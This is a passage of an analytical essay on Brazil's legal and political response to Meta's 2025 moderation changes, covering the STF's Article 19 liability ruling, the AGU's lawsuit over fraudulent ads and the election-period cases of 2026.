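The AGU responded on 14 January. León (2025) reported in *Por enquanto, fim de checagem de fatos é limitado aos EUA* that Meta's confirmation of the new hateful conduct policy had caused the AGU "grave concern". The AGU said that the changes did not comply with Brazilian law or do enough to protect fundamental rights. It said more cautiously that the policy itself could be "fertile ground" for violations of the law and the constitution. This second claim is easier to defend, because users would be the ones committing the violations.

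The AGU made a stronger point about Meta's credibility. In the Marco Civil trial, Meta's representatives had assured the STF that the company's existing voluntary content policies were enough to protect users' rights. Within weeks of the trial's opening, Meta loosened those policies on its own. Even a judge who liked the new rules could now see how quickly Meta could drop the old ones. The change weakened one of Meta's main arguments for keeping Article 19, though it did not prove that the article was unconstitutional.

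Other ministers made the connection less carefully. AI-generated videos circulating on Meta's platforms seemed to show the finance minister, Fernando Haddad, announcing taxes on pets and on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Congresso em Foco reported that Haddad blamed an alignment between technology companies and the far right and predicted difficult days. The videos showed how false posts could harm a government, but they were poor evidence about the end of fact-checking because Meta's programme was still running in Brazil.

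The AGU held a public hearing on 22 January, having first planned it for 16 January. It invited 41 people and organisations, seven of them platform companies, according to Congresso em Foco's *AGU faz audiência nesta quarta sobre mudanças da Meta; saiba quem vai*. Congresso em Foco reported that Meta, X, TikTok and Google's parent company, Alphabet, stayed away. Messias said he respected their decision and gave them until 24 January to send written comments.

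The official list from the AGU (2025) names 34 speakers, 11 in the room and the rest online. They included the heads of the fact-checking agencies Aos Fatos and Lupa, representatives of gay and transgender organisations, consumer and children's advocates, and academics. Not all the speakers wanted stricter liability; the EFF, which had defended the court-order rule, also sent one. Nobody from Meta was there to explain how the company would apply its new policy to Portuguese posts or to answer the charge that it had contradicted itself.

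Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's internet steering committee, criticised Meta's changes and worried that Congress had abandoned the debate on regulation, according to Congresso em Foco. *Propostas e contribuições para audiência pública para debate técnico* (2025), a submission from the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, likewise prioritised legislation over the STF trial. A statute could set out in advance which systems a platform must maintain and who checks them. The court could decide only the cases before it, but unlike Congress, it was already voting.

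The AGU therefore directed its effort mainly at the court. Mercado e Consumo's *Meta sob análise* explains that it was taking part in the Marco Civil trial as *amicus curiae*, an outside participant that gives the judges arguments without being a party. In its review of 2025, the AGU (2025) reported that it had compiled 78 contributions from the hearing and sent them to the STF. The contributions may have informed the June judgment, though three justices had already voted for wider liability before Zuckerberg's announcement.

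The AGU did not take Meta to court over the January changes that winter. It sued the company in April 2025, but over fraudulent advertisements that used government symbols and manipulated images, according to Gov.br's *AGU seeks legal action against Meta to curb social media scams* (2025).

### The PDT's petition to Moraes

The PDT tried a more drastic route. On 17 January it petitioned Moraes, as rapporteur of inquiry 4.874 on digital militias, to examine whether Meta's new policies helped the groups under investigation. The petition ends with three requests:

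- that he investigate whether Meta and its executives had deliberately made their networks an instrument of the crimes covered by the inquiry;
- that he order Meta to explain the immediate application of the new hateful conduct policy in Brazil;
- that he order Meta to say whether it had assessed how the changes might spread disinformation and help digital militias.

The second request asked about something Meta had largely conceded four days earlier. The third was more useful because it asked whether Meta had studied the likely effects before it acted, which neither the MPF nor the AGU had asked. An internal assessment could have shown what Meta knew about the risks, and the lack of one would also have been informative.

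The PDT based its first request on Moraes's April 2024 decision to make Musk a suspect. Moraes wrote in that decision that the criminal use of social networks could make companies liable and expose their administrators to prosecution for instigating crimes or taking part in them. The PDT argued that the same reasoning applied to Meta because the company had loosened its rules despite the government's warnings, and so had accepted the risk that criminals would take advantage.

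Unlike Meta, Musk had refused to obey court orders, an important difference that the comparison leaves out. The PDT also identified no account, post or criminal group that the new policy had helped in the ten days since the announcement. It offered a theory of how harm might occur, but a criminal case against Meta's executives would have needed evidence that they intended the harm or knowingly accepted it.

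The petition did not by itself open an investigation or oblige Moraes to grant any of the requests. The PDT used strong language but did not ask him to suspend Meta's services, restore the old hateful conduct policy or guarantee the future of fact-checking in Brazil.

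## The new liability rules, later cases against Meta and fact-checking in Brazil

The PDT had asked Moraes to act alone, but the change that mattered more to Meta came from the full court, where he had one of eleven votes. On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled 8–3 that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Under that article, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order. André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. Richter (2025) reported in *Court* that Nunes Marques argued that Congress should decide whether to create such liability, and that the person who caused the harm is responsible for it.

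### Moraes's vote

Moraes voted for wider liability on 12 June, when the court already had a majority for it, bringing the count to seven to one. *Moraes* (Marinho, 2025) gives the fullest account of his vote. Moraes said that self-regulation had failed and that nobody outside the companies could see how their algorithms worked. He did not object to technology companies having political or religious views, but said they could not then pose as neutral instruments. He argued that a platform should be held responsible for a post if it positions the post, boosts it and earns money from it.

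As evidence, he described a meeting that year at which he had asked company representatives how they dealt with pornography, child abuse and copyright. They told him that they removed about 93% of such material before anyone had liked it and sent the doubtful 7% to a committee. He asked whether they could do the same with clear cases of Nazism, racism and homophobia. By his account, they said yes, but only if all their competitors did it too, because such posts bring in likes and traffic.

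If that account is accurate, the companies had chosen to leave up posts they could have caught. But it is one judge's recollection of a private meeting, and Marinho does not report which companies answered. The comparison is also a little too simple, because software can match a pirated film against a reference copy, while whether a sentence is racist often depends on context. Moraes tried to address this by limiting his question to cases without doubt, and he read out an anonymous post so crudely racist that no context could have excused it.

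He also returned to the riots of 8 January 2023. He said that more than 300 of the people convicted had incriminated themselves by filming the destruction and immediately posting it to urge others to join, and that the networks let this go on all day. This is a better argument than his earlier claim that social networks were the riots' primary cause, because it concerns what the companies left up while the crimes were happening in public view.

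Moraes treated social networks as comparable to media companies, according to Folha do Progresso. Mendonça made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, that if networks are like the press, the state may not restrict their freedom to inform. The comparison alone can't settle the matter, because newspapers have press freedom and are also liable for what they print. Their editors also read everything before publication, which no platform of Meta's size does.

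### What now makes a platform liable

The justices agreed on a "thesis", a set of rules that every Brazilian court must follow until Congress passes a new law. It comes closest to Barroso's middle position. Fux had wanted platforms to remove any post a user complained about and go to court themselves if they disagreed, and the court did not go that far. As the STF published them in June 2025, the rules were these:

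| Content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general, and accounts reported as fake | If it leaves the content up after a notice, with no court order needed |
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | If it disobeys a court order |
| Identical copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | The platform must remove them after a notice, with no new court order |
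| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and illegal content spread by networks of bots | Without any notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| A closed list of grave crimes | Without any notice, but only if it has failed systemically |
| Private messages, email and closed video or voice meetings | If it disobeys a court order |

The closed list covers attacks on democracy, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination (including homophobia and transphobia), crimes against women because of their sex, sexual and other serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking. The court created a duty of care for this content, as Gilmar Mendes had called for in January. A platform fails systemically when it does not take adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. Adequate measures are those that provide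 the highest level of safety current technology allows for that kind of service.

Richter described the list as posts that platforms must remove once someone notifies them. Under the court's text, however, the duty exists before any notice, though a platform does not breach it by overlooking one post. If a user reports that post and the platform ignores the report, the ordinary notice rule applies.

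The position of the baker in Recife has hardly changed, because the false claim that she poisons her customers attacks her honour. If she reports the post and Meta leaves it up, Meta still owes her nothing. She has to go to court, and Meta escapes liability if it deletes the post within the judge's 48-hour deadline. The Supreme Court kept this rule so that platforms would not delete uncomfortable criticism whenever its target complained.

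Under the ruling, once a judge has found a post offensive, the person it targeted can have identical copies removed from every social network by sending a notice. The old rule required another court order.

Her position would be stronger if the facts were slightly different. If the author had paid Facebook to boost the post, the rule on advertising would probably apply and she might not need to send a notice, though it is unclear from the thesis how that rule fits with the exception for honour. If somebody had opened a fake profile in her name, her report would be enough to make Meta liable if it left the profile up. The woman whose case against Facebook led to the ruling had been impersonated in this way.

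### What the ruling requires of Meta's own policies

The ruling does not require fact-checking, so Meta could end its Brazilian fact-checking programme without breaching it. The thesis does not mention fact-checking, and falsehood is not one of its categories. A false post that breaks no law, such as an invented claim about a medieval king, creates no liability even if someone reports it. The court did order platforms to write their own rules, including a notice system, a fair procedure for users and annual transparency reports. Platforms must also keep complaint channels open to people without accounts and have a representative in Brazil with full powers to answer to courts and pay fines.

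The thesis does not change electoral law or the TSE's resolutions, so a false post about a candidate can have consequences that a similar post about a shop would not have.

The ruling bears much more directly on the other changes of January 2025. Incitement to discrimination is on the court's closed list, so Meta cannot simply wait for a user to report it, as it now does with milder violations. Meta can keep a hateful conduct policy looser than Brazilian law, since the court did not order it to change the text. But if the policy and the narrower scanning together left large amounts of homophobic incitement online, a Brazilian judge could now call that a systemic failure. Before June 2025, Meta's first defence would have been Article 19.

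### Meta's objection and the clarifications of June 2026

After six justices had voted for wider liability, Reuters asked Meta for comment. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2025), the company sent a 2024 statement warning that platforms could become "liable for virtually all types of content even without having been notified".

Meta wrote this before the final text existed, and the final text is narrower. Platforms can be liable for most content only after a notice, and for defamation only after a court order. The court also ruled out strict liability (liability without fault). Meta was more accurate about the rules' breadth, because "crimes and unlawful acts" covers a great deal of speech, and a moderator who receives a complaint has to guess what a court would later decide.

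The thesis also exempts platforms from paying compensation when they remove a post under the duty of care and a judge later finds it lawful, though the author can have the post restored. If a platform leaves up a post that turns out to be illegal, it may have to pay. A cautious company will therefore delete doubtful posts, as the EFF had predicted.

The court dealt with part of this problem a year later. On 17 June 2026, it finished judging 13 motions from companies and others asking it to clarify the ruling. *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* sets out the main change, an exception for reasonable doubt. A platform that keeps a post up after a notice is not liable if it shows, after a careful review, that there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was illegal. Flávio Dino voted against the exception. Meta now has a reason to study a reported post that is harsh but arguably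 lawful instead of deleting it at once. It also has a reason to keep records of how it decided, as Baker McKenzie advised companies to do.

Some of the other amendments were stricter on platforms, and others were more lenient. A platform that is liable after a notice is now jointly liable with the post's author, so the victim can claim the full sum from either. For advertisements and artificially spread content, the court replaced the "presumption of liability" with a presumption of fault that the platform can rebut. It also stopped singling out bots, since using automated tools is not illegal in itself. Platforms and authors may now ask a judge to block a removal under the duty of care before it happens.

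The court set no deadline for removing a post after a notice and did not define in detail what a valid notice must contain. Fux and Nunes Marques lost an argument over whether the duty of care should cover only manifestly illegal posts. Baker McKenzie expected the gaps in the rules to produce conflicting decisions. The justices recognised that the executive may regulate and supervise the new duties, and the government had already issued two decrees on the subject that year. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford University database of laws on platform liability, expects Congress to rewrite Article 19 along the lines of the ruling.

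The rules apply from 5 August 2025, including to older posts that stayed online after that date. Platforms had 60 days from 18 June 2026 to put the duty of care into practice, so the deadline fell in mid-August, less than two months before the general election. The court declared the decision final on the day it finished the case, so Meta cannot appeal further within Brazil.

### The lawsuit over fraudulent advertisements

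The AGU had already sued Meta's Brazilian company, on 28 April 2025, over advertisements that used the government's name to defraud people. The case rests on a study by NetLab, an internet research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which found 1,770 fraudulent advertisements active on Meta's platforms between 10 and 21 January 2025.

The timing had more to do with taxes than with Zuckerberg's announcement. From that month, Brazil's revenue service was to receive more information about payments through Pix, the instant-payment system. False rumours spread that Pix payments would be taxed, and the government withdrew the measure on 15 January, but the fraud continued. According to the AGU's *Ação Civil Pública*, a typical advertisement promised money that the viewer was supposedly owed and asked for a fee to release it. Of the 1,770 advertisements, 1,446 claimed to promote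 a real central bank service for recovering forgotten balances, and 718 came from pages posing as the federal government.

NetLab's researchers used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertising, and tested search terms until they had a set that returned fraudulent advertisements about financial policies. They collected those active in the twelve days and examined each one by hand. They judged that 1,244, or 70.3%, used material altered with AI, often videos in which politicians appeared to tell viewers how to claim the money. These politicians included Haddad, the finance minister, and Nikolas Ferreira, an opposition congressman. Campos da Silva (2025) adds that only 151 advertisers had paid for all the advertisements.

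The researchers searched for fraud, so their figures can't show what share of Meta's advertising in Brazil is fraudulent. The count of 1,770 is a minimum, because other search terms might have found more. The sample is good evidence for the AGU's narrower claim that Meta's checks missed obvious cases. Many of the advertisements carried Brazil's coat of arms above the name of a private individual or a programme that does not exist. Another search in April found at least 240 more.

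The AGU argued that the case did not depend on Article 19 at all. Meta sells advertising, reviews it and helps the buyer choose an audience, so in the AGU's view it is a party to the fraud and not just the host of somebody else's post. The AGU asked the court to order Meta to:

- block advertisements that misuse federal symbols, within 30 days;
- block those that misuse the faces of senior officials who request protection, within 60 days;
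- pay at least R$50,000 for each day it missed either deadline;
- give up what it earned from the 1,770 advertisements and pay collective damages, all of it to a public fund.

It said it was only asking Meta to apply its own advertising rules, and pointed out that the company already used facial recognition against such scams in the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union. That makes it hard for Meta to argue that the second request is technically impossible.

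Meta declined to comment on the suit, Rede Onda Digital reported, and no ruling in it appears to be public. The STF's decision two months later gives the AGU limited help. Its presumption against platforms for paid content fits the case very well, but it covers only conduct from August 2025 onwards, and the advertisements in the study date from January. The AGU had also cited Toffoli's proposal of strict liability for advertising, which the full court did not adopt. The presumption should help more with the AGU's requests about future advertisements.

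### Fact-checking and Community Notes by late 2026

Meta's fact-checking programme still runs in Brazil, where Community Notes have not yet replaced it. In September 2026 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, but not in Brazil.

Language could explain Brazil's omission, as a test in Spanish needs only one pool of contributors. The October election or the new liability rules could also explain it, although the rules have little to do with notes, which do not remove content. These explanations are guesses. Meta's conduct does not amount to a promise to keep the fact-checking programme. It told the AGU in January 2025 that it was waiting because it wanted to improve notes first, and a successful test nearby would remove that reason.

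In the United States, Meta counts 1.4 million contributors, about twenty times as many as a year earlier, and about 50,000 notes, little more than three times as many. If both years' totals refer to notes written, output per volunteer has fallen, which supports critics who doubt that volunteers can replace professionals. If the newer total counts only published notes, it is a large improvement on the September 2025 figure of roughly 900. Many contributors may also have joined just to rate other people's notes, which the system needs as much as writing. The totals don't measure how quickly notes appear, which may matter most for a false post during an election campaign.

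In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced the January changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. It urged the company to keep assessing how well notes work compared with fact-checking. Such a comparison would be more useful to Brazil than the totals, because it could measure both systems on the same false posts.

### The 2026 election cases

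In January 2025 the government worried that Meta would remove too little content, but in October 2026, during the election campaign, the Justice Ministry objected that Meta was restricting accounts without explaining why. The ministry asked for an audit of the company's algorithms and for Meta to reverse unexplained restrictions before the presidential runoff, according to Fontes (2026) in *Governo aciona MPF contra Meta e propõe multa de R$ 500 mil*. It took the matter to the national data protection agency and federal prosecutors, as Marques (2026) reported in *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais*.

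Meta denied on 16 October that it was interfering in the election, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula sugere ao MPF ação contra a Meta* (2026). The denial answers a charge of bias better than a complaint about transparency, because a company can ban accounts arbitrarily without favouring any candidate.

The MPF sued on 21 October, four days before the runoff, over what it called arbitrary account bans. The suit complains of too much removal, which suggests that Brazilian authorities don't always want Meta to delete more. This is more consistent with the MPF's letter of January 2025, which also asked Meta to explain how it decides what stays up. The STF's ruling gives prosecutors an argument, since platforms must now let users understand why they removed a post and appeal. The bans also came soon after the deadline for the duty of care, so the new rules may have made Meta more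 cautious, but the dates alone don't establish this.

Justice Flávio Dino, who had voted against the exception for reasonable doubt, ordered a police inquiry in the same period. Such an inquiry gathers evidence for a possible criminal case and is not a finding against the company.

On 10 November, the TSE went further and unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million for disobeying court orders during the elections, according to *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões* (Alves, 2026). This case comes closest of any against Meta to what Moraes had warned about in January 2025. He had praised the company's obedience only months before that warning. The fine is about a quarter of what X paid to return to Brazil.
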